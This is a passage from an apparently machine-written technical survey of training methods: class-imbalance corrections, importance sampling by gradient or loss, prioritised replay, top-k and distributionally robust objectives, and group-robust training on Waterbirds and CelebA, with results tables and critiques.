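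| Generalised logit adjustment | 20.7 | 53.7 | 50.4 |

The new losses also did better than logit adjustment at a ratio of 1,000, where the class-aware loss was slightly ahead. But Cortes and colleagues chose r from ten values on validation data and kept τ at 1 for ordinary logit adjustment, so the new losses were tuned more. They also cut the test sets to the same class proportions as the training sets. A CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so at a ratio of 100 the rarest class keeps about one, and its measured error rate depends largely on chance. The gains of 1.6 and 2.5 points on the CIFAR sets are promising but need confirmation on full test sets.

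### Resampling, reweighting and retraining the classifier

Inverse-frequency weights are consistent, but they do worse than no weights in that table, partly because of when training applies them. Cao and colleagues compared corrections applied from the start of training with corrections applied from epoch 160 of 200, when the learning rate first drops. These are their error rates on the balanced test sets at an imbalance ratio of 100.

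| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 61.7 |
| Resampling from the start | 29.5 | 66.6 |
| Reweighting from the start | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| Resampling from epoch 160 | 25.5 | 59.7 |
| Reweighting from epoch 160 | 25.1 | 59.3 |
| Class margins, and reweighting from epoch 160 | 23.0 | 58.0 |

When the correction is applied matters much more than the choice between resampling and reweighting. To see why, Cao and colleagues took networks from just before the learning rate dropped and trained new linear classifiers on their internal features, using balanced data. The features from unweighted training worked best. Early correction therefore seems to harm the general image features the network learns, while late correction mostly moves the boundaries between classes.

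Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, train the representation and the classifier separately. They first train the whole network with ordinary sampling, usually for 90 epochs. They then freeze everything except the last layer, reset that layer and train it for 10 epochs, sampling every class with equal probability. The second stage minimises an estimate of the balanced loss, but only over the parameters of the last layer.

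They tested this on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each, on a similar set of scene images, and on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally imbalanced collection of images of 8,142 species. Sampling that gradually moved from ordinary to class-balanced worked best when they trained all layers together, but ordinary sampling produced the best features when they retrained the classifier separately.

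Kang and colleagues also found a correction that needs no retraining. After ordinary training, common classes tend to have longer weight vectors in the last layer, so the correction divides each vector by a power of its length. Menon and colleagues found that this pattern appeared when the optimiser was SGD but vanished or reversed when it was Adam. Their own comparison used SGD and gave the following balanced errors.

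| Method | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Class margins | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| Rescaled weight vectors, best power | 58.8 | 49.4 | 34.1 |
| Logit adjustment after training, τ = 1 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Logit adjustment in the loss, τ = 1 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

On the two larger datasets, the last three methods are within a point of one another. Cao and colleagues' combination of margins and late reweighting did better than all three on iNaturalist, with an error of 32.0%.

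These simple corrections remain in use. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) freezes the features, as Kang and colleagues did, and retrains the classifier with balanced softmax, another name for the logit-adjusted loss. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the class frequencies in the adjustment with the class shares implied by the model's predictions. This change raised the accuracy of a retrained classifier from 49.6% to 50.1% on ImageNet-LT and from 71.2% to 72.6% on iNaturalist. The best ImageNet-LT result in that comparison was 58.1%.

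Pretraining on other data can matter more than correcting for class frequency. *SciLT* (2026) finds that fine-tuning large pretrained models gives much higher accuracy on ImageNet-LT than training from scratch, especially for rare classes, but only slightly higher accuracy on iNaturalist, whose classes are much more fine-grained.

One fixed offset per class may also not be enough if a network's errors depend on the input, because the network may need a large correction between two classes on some photographs and a small one on others. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Logit Adjustment* that no fixed offset can recover the best ranking when the same two classes need incompatible corrections on different inputs.

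### When the test classes are not balanced

Benchmarks use balanced test sets, but a deployed model may encounter any mix of classes. If class y has share π_y in training and s_y in use, and p(x|y) stays the same, the importance ratio is s_y/π_y, and error is lowest when the model predicts the class with the largest p(y|x) s_y/π_y. With logit adjustment, this means adding ln s_y to the adjusted scores, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes. The paper stresses that the method needs accurate probabilities from the model. A network trained with the focal loss would therefore need the recovery formula first.

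Suppose 10% of the animals in a new region are lynx. The photograph with adjusted scores of 4.01 and 5.62 then scores 3.90 for deer and 3.31 for lynx, so the prediction goes back to "deer". If the new region has the same mixture as the training set, the two corrections cancel and the unadjusted model is best. The balanced rule would label this photograph "lynx" there, with a 95% chance of being wrong.

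Cao and colleagues tested a version of their margin loss for cases where the class shares of the test set are known before training. Its margins are proportional to (n′_j/n_j)^(1/4), where n′_j is the number of test examples in class j and n_j is the number of training examples. They gave CIFAR-10 a long-tailed test set with the classes in a different random order from the training set. The error fell from 31.0% with ordinary training to 14.4%, and from 28.5% to 13.0% with a second random order. If the test shares are unknown or change over time, adjusting the scores after training has a practical advantage over weights, because a new estimate of the shares requires only new offsets, not retraining.

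## Sampling by gradient size or loss to train faster

Importance sampling aims to minimise the training objective in less time by choosing which examples to process. Unlike class-frequency weighting, it does not change the objective itself. Late in training, a network already fits most examples and their gradients are close to zero, so uniform sampling spends much of its time on steps that barely change the model.

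### The sampling probabilities with the least noise

Write g_i for the gradient of the loss on example i and ḡ for the mean gradient over all n examples. As explained earlier, drawing example i with probability q_i and stepping along g_i/(n q_i) gives an expected step of ḡ, whatever the probabilities. The variance of the step, summed over the parameters, is

(1/n²) Σ ‖g_i‖²/q_i − ‖ḡ‖².

Only the first term depends on the probabilities. Since they add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

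(Σ ‖g_i‖)² = (Σ (‖g_i‖/√q_i) √q_i)² ≤ Σ ‖g_i‖²/q_i,

with equality exactly when q_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖. The variance is therefore lowest when the sampler draws each example in proportion to its gradient norm.

Sampling examples A to D in proportion to their gradient norms gives them probabilities of 0.035, 0.096, 0.434 and 0.434. The variance falls from 1.71 under equal sampling to 1.01, about the same reduction as increasing the batch size by 68%. Every corrected step has the same length, 1.12, which is the mean gradient norm.

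The objective is still the average training loss. C and D take up 87% of the draws, but the correction multiplies each of their gradients by 0.58 and A's by 7.2, so the wrong label on D and the correct label on C have the same expected influence as before. This kind of sampling is meant to save time, and it gives no reason to expect a better minimum.

### Estimating gradient size cheaply

An ordinary backward pass computes one gradient for the whole batch. Computing each example's gradient norm takes much more work, and the norms change at every step. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) note in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that an earlier attempt to apply the theory directly needed clusters of GPU workers just to compute the sampling probabilities.

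Katharopoulos and Fleuret use an upper bound on each example's gradient norm. By the chain rule, the gradient for any layer's weights is the product of the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs of the network's final activation, a factor for the layers in between, and the layer's input. They replace the last two factors with a constant, arguing that standard initialisation and normalisation make them similar across examples. The remaining factor can be computed with only a forward pass. In a two-class model with cross-entropy, its magnitude is 1 − p_t.

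The loss is another proxy for the gradient norm. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) compared losses with exact gradient norms for the first 20,000 examples of several training runs. Examples with large gradients always had high losses, but on Penn Treebank, a text dataset, some examples with high losses had very small gradients. Sampling by loss draws those examples often, which wastes computation.

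The table shows how well each proxy does on the four examples, with the correction applied.

| Drawn in proportion to | A | B | C | D | Variance of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal sampling) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.71 |
| Gradient norm | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 1.01 |
| Last-layer bound, 1 − p_t | 0.024 | 0.195 | 0.390 | 0.390 | 1.10 |
| Loss | 0.014 | 0.135 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 1.07 |

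Sampling by either proxy achieves most of the possible reduction here. The loss happens to do slightly better than the bound in this tiny model, but Katharopoulos and Fleuret consider the loss a rather poor approximation to the gradient norm in deep networks.

Even a forward pass over the whole dataset would take too long. Their algorithm therefore draws a large batch of B examples at equal probability, runs a forward pass on it, and then samples a smaller batch of b examples for the full update. It does this only when the gradients are uneven enough to justify the extra work. The test uses the equivalent increase in batch size, whose formula simplifies to

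τ = B Σ q_i²,

where the q_i are the sampling probabilities within the large batch. For A to D, τ is 1.55. The true figure of 1.68 is a little higher because the formula leaves out ‖ḡ‖².

If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the sampled update takes B + 3b units of time and an equally precise ordinary update takes 3τb. With B = 3b, sampling saves time when τ is above 2. This would happen if, for example, fewer than half the examples had nonzero gradients and those gradients had equal norms. Early in training, the gradient norms are nearly equal, so the algorithm starts with ordinary sampling.

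Katharopoulos and Fleuret tested the method on image classification, fine-tuning and sequence classification. For the same running time, it lowered the training loss by up to a factor of ten and the test error by a relative 5% to 17%. A relative reduction of 17% would take an error rate from 10% to 8.3%. The much larger effect on the training loss is to be expected, since the method only speeds up the minimisation of that loss.

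*Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) also scores examples by a gradient at the network's output. In classification, it more often samples examples near the boundaries between classes, where changing the parameters has the most effect.

All these scores go out of date as the model changes, and sampling with old scores can make training noisier than equal sampling would. For example, if the probabilities computed for A to D are still in use when all four gradients have the same norm, the mean squared step is 2.7 times what it would be under equal sampling, because A and B are rarely drawn and get large corrections when they are.

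The problem is smaller when the unevenness comes from the design of the task. *Binary Discrete Diffusion* (Casado Noguerales, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) trains models to restore sequences corrupted to a random degree t. For large vocabularies, the corruption destroys most of the information at small t, so sampling t uniformly uses most training steps on inputs with little left to learn from. The paper instead draws t with density proportional to 1/t and multiplies the loss by a factor proportional to t, which leaves the objective unchanged. This substantially improved training with vocabularies of 1,024 tokens or more and made no difference with vocabularies of nine or fewer.

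### When some examples take longer to process

Minimising the variance of a step makes sense if every step takes equally long. In language models, the computation grows with the length of the text. Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Learning*, minimise the total cost of reaching a given error instead. If c_i is the cost of example i and G_i a bound on its gradient norm, the average cost of a step is Σ q_i c_i and the number of steps needed is proportional to Σ G_i²/q_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

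(Σ q_i c_i)(Σ G_i²/q_i) ≥ (Σ G_i √c_i)²,

with equality when q_i is proportional to G_i/√c_i. A text four times as long as another, with the same gradient norm, should therefore come up half as often.

Mohri and colleagues applied the rule to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a language model writes several responses to each problem. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. They found that the size of the advantage closely tracks the gradient norm, and computing the advantage takes almost no computation. They sampled responses by advantage and length, and kept the correcting weights.

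With Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the method matched the baseline's best score on a set of competition math problems with 51% fewer tokens. The baseline was improving very slowly by then, so a small difference in accuracy corresponded to a large number of tokens. When the baseline only had to come close to the sampler's accuracy, the reduction was 17%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose only from 78.5% to 78.8%.

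These counts cover only the tokens used to update the model, not the work of generating the responses. Part of the saving comes from avoiding problems whose responses are all right or all wrong, from which the model learns nothing because every advantage is zero. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a slightly smoothed version of the sampler needed 32% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO to match its peak, but only 13% fewer when both runs filtered out such problems.

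### Prioritised experience replay

The best-known example of a partial correction also comes from reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to play a video game by estimating the future reward of each action. It stores its past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and trains on random samples of them. The temporal-difference (TD) error δ is the difference between the network's estimate for an action and a better-informed estimate computed from the reward and the next state.

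Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw transition i with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α,

where the priority p_i is |δ_i| plus a small constant, or one divided by the transition's rank when sorted by |δ|. With a squared-error loss, |δ| is the size of the gradient at the network's output, so the first version resembles the last-layer bound. The exponent α softens the preference for large errors. Always replaying the largest error would make training sensitive to noisy rewards and keep it on a small part of the memory.

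The correcting weight is

w_i = (1/(N P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored transitions. Training divides the weights by the largest one, so they only ever shrink a step. At β = 1 the correction is complete. Schaul and colleagues start β at 0.4 for priorities based on |δ|, with α = 0.6, and raise it steadily to 1 by the end of training.

With a partial correction, each transition's weight in the expected update is its sampling probability times its importance weight. This product is proportional to P(i)^(1−β), and so to |δ_i|^(α(1−β)), which is |δ_i|^0.36 at the start of training. A transition with ten times the error of another is then sampled 4 times as often and has 2.3 times the weight in the expected update. If the targets stay fixed, the expected step follows the gradient of Σ |δ_i|^2.36 instead of Σ δ_i². The exponent falls to 2 as β rises to 1, so training ends on the ordinary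 squared error.

Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the bias changes the solution, but conjecture that it matters little early on, when the agent's behaviour and its targets are changing anyway. The trade-off, according to the survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), is that a full correction slows learning from the transitions that the method prioritizes. Schaul and colleagues also see a benefit in this slowdown, because many small steps follow a curved loss surface better than a few large ones.

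DQN with prioritised replay did better than DQN with equal sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. Schaul and colleagues tuned α and the starting β on eight games and used a quarter of the usual step size, because the sampled gradients were larger. The experiment tested the whole method at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from less noise and how much from the changed objective. They also mention a 2007 experiment in which Hinton sampled handwritten digits by error, with a correction, and trained about three times as fast. The same two formulas appear in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies prioritised replay to language models.

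### Sampling by loss without a correction

Many later methods drop the correction, which turns the sampling rule into a weighting rule. Sampling in proportion to the current loss then minimises the sum of squared losses, just as weighting by the loss does. On examples A to D, the expected step moves the first parameter by −0.92 instead of −0.48 and the second by 0.05 instead of 0.11. The model therefore learns more slowly to use the second feature, which determines the true label.

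Online batch selection, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in 2015, samples by the rank of an example's loss. Rank-based sampling also has an explicit objective. Sort the losses from highest to lowest and let position k have a fixed probability q_k. A small change in the parameters leaves the order unchanged unless two losses are tied, so the expected step is the gradient of

Σ q_k ℓ_(k), where ℓ_(k) is the kth highest loss.

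The top-k loss behind OHEM is the special case that samples only the k examples with the highest losses, each with equal probability. Online batch selection uses each example's most recently computed loss, which may be out of date, so it follows this objective only approximately. Katharopoulos and Fleuret also criticise the method for having many settings, which control when to compute the losses, when to sort them and how to turn ranks into probabilities.

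*Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang et al., 2019) describes Selective-Backprop, which also weights examples by rank but doesn't store the ranks. It runs a forward pass on each new example, finds the percentile of its loss among recent losses rather than across the whole dataset, and runs the backward pass with a probability equal to that percentile raised to a power.

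Cheng, Li and Bian (2025), in *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling*, argue that a single loss is too noisy a guide. They keep a running score s_i for each example and sample in proportion to w_i:

w_i(t) = 0.2 s_i(t−1) + 0.8 ℓ_i(t), and s_i(t) = 0.9 s_i(t−1) + 0.1 ℓ_i(t).

If an example's loss has long been 1.0 and jumps to 2.0, its weight rises to 1.8. Because the weights depend on past losses, they are not a function of the current parameters alone, and the expected step need not be the gradient of any function. When losses change slowly, the rule is close to sampling in proportion to current loss, so it approximately minimises the sum of squared losses. Training samples all examples equally in the first and last 5% of epochs, so it ends by minimising the average training loss.

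Cheng and colleagues prove that weighting by loss speeds up convergence under idealised conditions, including that a single setting of the parameters brings every loss to zero. In that case, weights cannot change the set of minima. They concede that their sharper convergence bound does not by itself establish faster training.

In the experiments, each step ran a forward pass on a large batch and a backward pass on a quarter of it. The table gives accuracy or average score in percent, with the running time saved in brackets.

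| Sampling rule | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-Large | GLUE language tasks, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 81.1 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| Highest losses only | 80.9 (12%) | 84.2 (38%) | 80.9 (21%) |
| In proportion to loss | 80.5 (12%) | 84.3 (36%) | 82.6 (21%) |
| Evolved | 81.1 (11%) | 84.7 (26%) | 83.9 (20%) |
| Evolved, with 20% of the data dropped each epoch | 80.6 (31%) | 85.0 (41%) | 83.6 (33%) |

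The largest saving, 45%, came in a pretraining run that lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Training only on the examples with the highest losses lowered scores most on the smaller language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 74.0 to 63.2.

Training on less data saves time however the examples are chosen, so random selection is an important control. In a separate test, dropping data at random saved about a fifth of the time but lowered scores by 1.1 points on one language task and 0.2 on another. Evolved sampling saved slightly less time and raised scores by 1.2 and 0.1 points, which is modest evidence that the choice of examples matters.

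For language models, *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (Rasal, 2026) predicts each text's loss from four features, including its length and share of rare words. It takes 57% of examples from the third with the highest predicted losses, 29% from the middle third and 14% from the lowest. Without a correction, this is equivalent to weighting the losses in those thirds by 1.71, 0.87 and 0.42. The objective also changes every 100 steps, when the predictor is updated.

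From step 4,000 onwards, the evaluation loss of a 130-million-parameter model was 6% to 13% lower than with equal sampling. This result is doubtful because the losses are around 0.005, which means the model gives each next token a probability of about 99.5%, far more than a model of this size could achieve on ordinary text. At step 6,000, the predicted losses had no correlation with the real ones, yet the reported advantage was 11%.

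### Tests at equal budgets and with wrong labels

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Kaddour, Key and colleagues, in *No Train No Gain* (2023), gave every method the same compute budget and let the baseline's learning rate decay fully within it. Models improve markedly as the learning rate falls, so a long baseline run cut off early looks worse than a short run planned for the budget. When they pretrained BERT and T5, two older language models, with Selective-Backprop and with RHO-LOSS, which scores examples using held-out data, the gains over ordinary training vanished. We can conclude little about newer samplers from this result, but few later studies use such a strict baseline.

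Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, tested corrected sampling by gradient norm. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, with randomly changed labels, and with changed labels on the highest-gradient examples. They also tested sampling by their own score, which favours examples whose loss rank varies most across three small, briefly trained networks. A mislabelled example tends to rank as hard in all three, so its score is low. Each sampler kept the full correction. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

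| Training labels | Equal sampling | By gradient norm | By disagreement in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| 10% wrong, at random | 87.8 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% wrong, at random | 77.7 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| 10% wrong, highest gradients | 86.6 | 10.0 | 89.3 |
| 25% wrong, highest gradients | 74.9 | 10.0 | 84.5 |

Gradient-norm sampling did worse than equal sampling even on clean data, by 2.9 points. The variance proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes current gradient norms. Horváth and colleagues computed the norms once, from a network trained for 20 epochs, and used them unchanged for all 160 epochs of the main run. Katharopoulos and Fleuret computed new scores for every sampled batch and found lower test errors than with equal sampling. Old scores may explain the difference between the two results, but no run used refreshed norms to test this.

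The collapse to 10%, which is chance on ten classes, is also hard to interpret. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gradient-norm sampler drew mislabelled examples 83% of the time. But the training runs diverged, and the final networks had not learned the wrong labels. The disagreement sampler also collapsed in a few other runs, until Horváth and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. They did not repeat the gradient-norm runs with this change, and they used only three seeds per setting.

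When some labels were randomly wrong, gradient-norm sampling did better than equal sampling, even though it drew the mislabelled examples 2.5 to 5.9 times as often. The final network reproduced fewer than 5% of the wrong labels, compared with more than half under equal sampling. This counts against the study's hypothesis that networks memorise wrong labels because those examples are sampled often.

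A simpler explanation is that noisy steps may have kept the network from fitting its training data closely, which would hurt with clean labels and help with wrong ones. Early stopping has a similar effect. When equal sampling was stopped at its best epoch, chosen on the test set, it reached 88.8% and 84.8% with random wrong labels, within 1.2 points of gradient-norm sampling.

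## Worst-case objectives, wrong labels and easy-first weighting

Training only on the k examples with the highest losses, as OHEM does within each image, can protect a model against some differences between the training data and the data it is later used on. Other methods start with the lowest-loss examples, because a high loss may come from a wrong label.

### The average top-k loss

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, studied the mean of the k highest losses in a training set of n examples,

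L_k = (1/k) [ℓ_(1) + ℓ_(2) + … + ℓ_(k)].

L_k, the mean of the k largest losses among the n training examples, equals the average training loss when k = n and the maximum loss when k = 1. If k = αn, L_k is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the training losses at level α, which is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses.

L_k is also the highest weighted loss an adversary can reach by spreading a total weight of 1 over the examples, with at most 1/k on any one of them. The adversary's best choice is to put 1/k on each of the k examples with the highest losses. On examples A to D with k = 2, C and D get weight 1/2 each and the objective is 1.61.

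A dual form avoids the sorting. For any threshold λ and any weights w_i that the adversary may choose,

Σ w_i ℓ_i = λ + Σ w_i (ℓ_i − λ) ≤ λ + (1/k) Σ max(0, ℓ_i − λ).

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the other weights to 1/k can only increase the sum. The two sides are equal when λ is the kth highest loss and the adversary chooses the weights that maximise the weighted loss, so L_k is the minimum of the right-hand side over λ. In the example, λ = 0 gives 1.89 and λ = 1 gives 1.61. SGD can minimise the right-hand side over θ and λ together. It updates θ on an example only if the example's loss is above λ, and it adjusts λ until about k of the n losses exceed it.

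Fan and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight small datasets and chose k on validation data. With the logistic loss, the best k lowered the test error from 20.5% to 16.8% on the Monk dataset and from 14.3% to 11.7% on the Australian dataset. On Spambase, the best k gave the ordinary average. The maximum loss did worse than the average on all eight datasets.

Their theory explains why k must not be too small. For two classes and a decreasing convex loss, L_k can be classification-calibrated only if k/n is at least the error rate of the best possible classifier. For the hinge loss, any k/n above twice that rate is enough. If 10% of the labels are randomly wrong in an otherwise clear-cut problem, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 10%. Then k must be at least n/10, and for the hinge loss any k above n/5 is enough.

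### Guarantees under other distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) extends the game to other sets of weights. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, minimise the highest expected loss over all distributions Q whose divergence from the training distribution P is at most ρ. With the chi-squared divergence, this worst-case loss is the minimum over η of

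η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(E[max(0, ℓ − η)²]).

It has the same structure as the dual form of L_k, but uses the root mean square of the excess loss instead of the mean. CVaR is a limiting case of the same family.

The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's expected loss under every distribution in the set. With CVaR at level 0.2, the set includes every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, whether or not anyone has identified it. The bound can also hold for test data from a different distribution than the training data, but only if that distribution is in the set. Duchi and Namkoong also point out that under milder shifts the robust model may not do better than one trained the ordinary way.

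The bound also concerns the expected loss, while training uses only a sample. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the worst-case loss of a model fitted to n examples approaches the best possible value at a rate of about 1/√n for the chi-squared divergence, and more slowly for sets that allow more extreme weights. Their theorem does not cover the CVaR limit. Fan and colleagues bound the classification error of SVMs trained on the top-k loss, but only on new data from the training distribution. A large network may fit every training example, in which case its worst-case training loss is close to zero even if it performs poorly on new data.

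The tilted loss varies the emphasis smoothly. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as

(1/t) ln [(1/n) Σ exp(t ℓ_i)].

The tilted loss, (1/t) log(mean of exp(t ℓ_i)), approaches the average loss as t goes to 0 and the maximum loss as t grows. Its gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(t ℓ_i). For t above 0, it equals the weighted average loss minus 1/t times the weights' KL divergence from equal weights, when an adversary chooses the weights to maximize this difference. A negative t makes the weights fall as the loss rises. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites work in which a negative t produced models that withstand corrupted training data.

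With t fixed, the tilted training loss does not approach the ordinary expected loss as the amount of data grows. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) therefore counts the difference between the two as part of the generalisation error.

### AdaBoost and the cost of wrong labels

AdaBoost (Freund and Schapire, 1997) is an older method whose difficulty weights follow from a loss. It combines many simple classifiers in a weighted vote f(x). After each round, it raises the weights of the examples the newest classifier got wrong, lowers the weights of those that classifier got right, and trains the next classifier on the reweighted data. This procedure is gradient descent on the exponential loss Σ exp(−y_i f(x_i)), one simple classifier at a time (*The perils of being unhinged*, 2021). Each example's weight is the size of its term's slope, exp(−y_i f(x_i)). With the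 logistic model's scores for A to D, the weights would be 0.05, 0.67, 4 and 4.

These weights have no upper limit. An example with a score of 5 for the wrong class gets a weight of 148, whereas the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this as the reason that LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, is less affected by wrong labels.

Even the logistic loss can fail when some labels are wrong. Long and Servedio proved that for any rate of random label noise below one half, and any convex loss of this type, there is a learning problem on which the minimiser does no better than chance, although a good classifier exists. A convex decreasing loss is steepest where the model disagrees most with the label, so a wrong label keeps its influence however clearly the other data contradict it. A non-convex loss can flatten out there, which reduces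 that influence. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, a method with a non-convex loss, overcame random noise. *A more robust boosting algorithm* likewise found a non-convex loss much more robust than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's problem.

### Known groups on Waterbirds and CelebA

If the developer knows which groups matter, the adversary can choose among those groups instead of among single examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the highest group loss,

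max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ_i, summed over the n_g examples in group g.

The group DRO algorithm keeps one weight per group. It multiplies the weight by an exponential of the group's current loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies each group's gradients by its weight. The expected loss on any mixture of the groups is at most that of the worst group, so group DRO protects against any change in the groups' proportions.

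The Waterbirds dataset was made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training birds match their background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 images. A model can score well on average by relying on the background in Waterbirds or on gender in CelebA, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

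With standard settings, the networks fitted every group in the training set almost perfectly, so group DRO had little loss left to reweight. Its worst-group test accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, compared with 60.0% and 41.1% for ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented the perfect fit and raised group DRO's accuracy to 84.6% and 86.7%. Under the same penalty, ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8% because it fitted the small groups poorly. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size, to allow for overfitting in small groups. This raised group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

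Fixed weights can do nearly as well as group DRO. After a wider search over settings, sampling all groups equally reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where equal sampling reached 64.8% and group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, some fixed weights yield the same model as the worst-case objective, but such weights may not exist if the loss is non-convex.

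The guarantee covers only groups that appear in the training data and have the same make-up at test time. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% on Waterbirds, but only 27.6% when the training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group between training and test, and most existing methods lost accuracy.

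### Finding the groups from a model's errors

Labelling every training example by group takes a lot of work, so *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's mistakes as a substitute for these labels. The method, JTT, trains an ordinary network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats each of these examples a fixed number of times, so the second stage minimises an explicit weighted loss with fixed weights.

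On Waterbirds, the collected errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped every collected example for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the benefit came from the mix of groups and hardly depended on the difficulty of particular images.

JTT did much better than CVaR training, which also raises the weights of high-loss examples but selects them again at every step. CVaR's selected set shifted between groups, and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. JTT similarly lost accuracy when it updated its set of errors often, reaching 77.1% when it collected them again every 10 epochs.

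JTT trains without group labels but uses them to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. JTT's high worst-group accuracy therefore depends on model selection as well as on the weights. Group labels for only 119 validation images were enough on Waterbirds.

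Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with simpler ones. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and again chose among them using group-labelled validation data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) from both studies.

| Method | Waterbirds, JTT study | Waterbirds, balancing study | CelebA, JTT study | CelebA, balancing study |
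|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 79.7 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | – | 64.4 | – |
| JTT | 86.7 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| Equal sampling of classes | – | 86.1 | – | 82.9 |
| Equal sampling of groups | – | 87.6 | – | 84.3 |
| All groups cut to the smallest size | – | 89.1 | – | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 86.9 |

Better settings improved ordinary training so much that JTT no longer had an advantage. Discarding most of the data to equalise the groups worked about as well as group DRO on both datasets and took about a seventh of the time per epoch. MultiNLI was again the exception, with 78.0% for group DRO and at most 69.6% for balancing. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, every method lost an average of 10 to 24 points across four datasets.

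Later work has changed these results little when the labels are clean. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA for their own method, compared with 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO. Some newer comparisons, such as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), mark the methods that use group-labelled validation data for model selection and evaluate the others at the last epoch.

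### Easy examples first

Self-paced learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2010, starts with the examples the model finds easiest. Its objective, as *Self-Paced Multi-Task Clustering* (2018) restates it, is

Σ v_i ℓ_i(θ) − λ Σ v_i,

which training minimises over both the parameters θ and the weights v_i, each between 0 and 1. The second term rewards inclusion, since every example with weight 1 lowers the objective by λ. For fixed parameters, the best weight is therefore 1 if the loss is below λ and 0 if it is above. Training alternates between choosing the weights and updating the parameters, and gradually raises λ until it includes every example. *STaSy* (2022) uses the same objective, with λ written as 1/K, to train a generator of synthetic tables.

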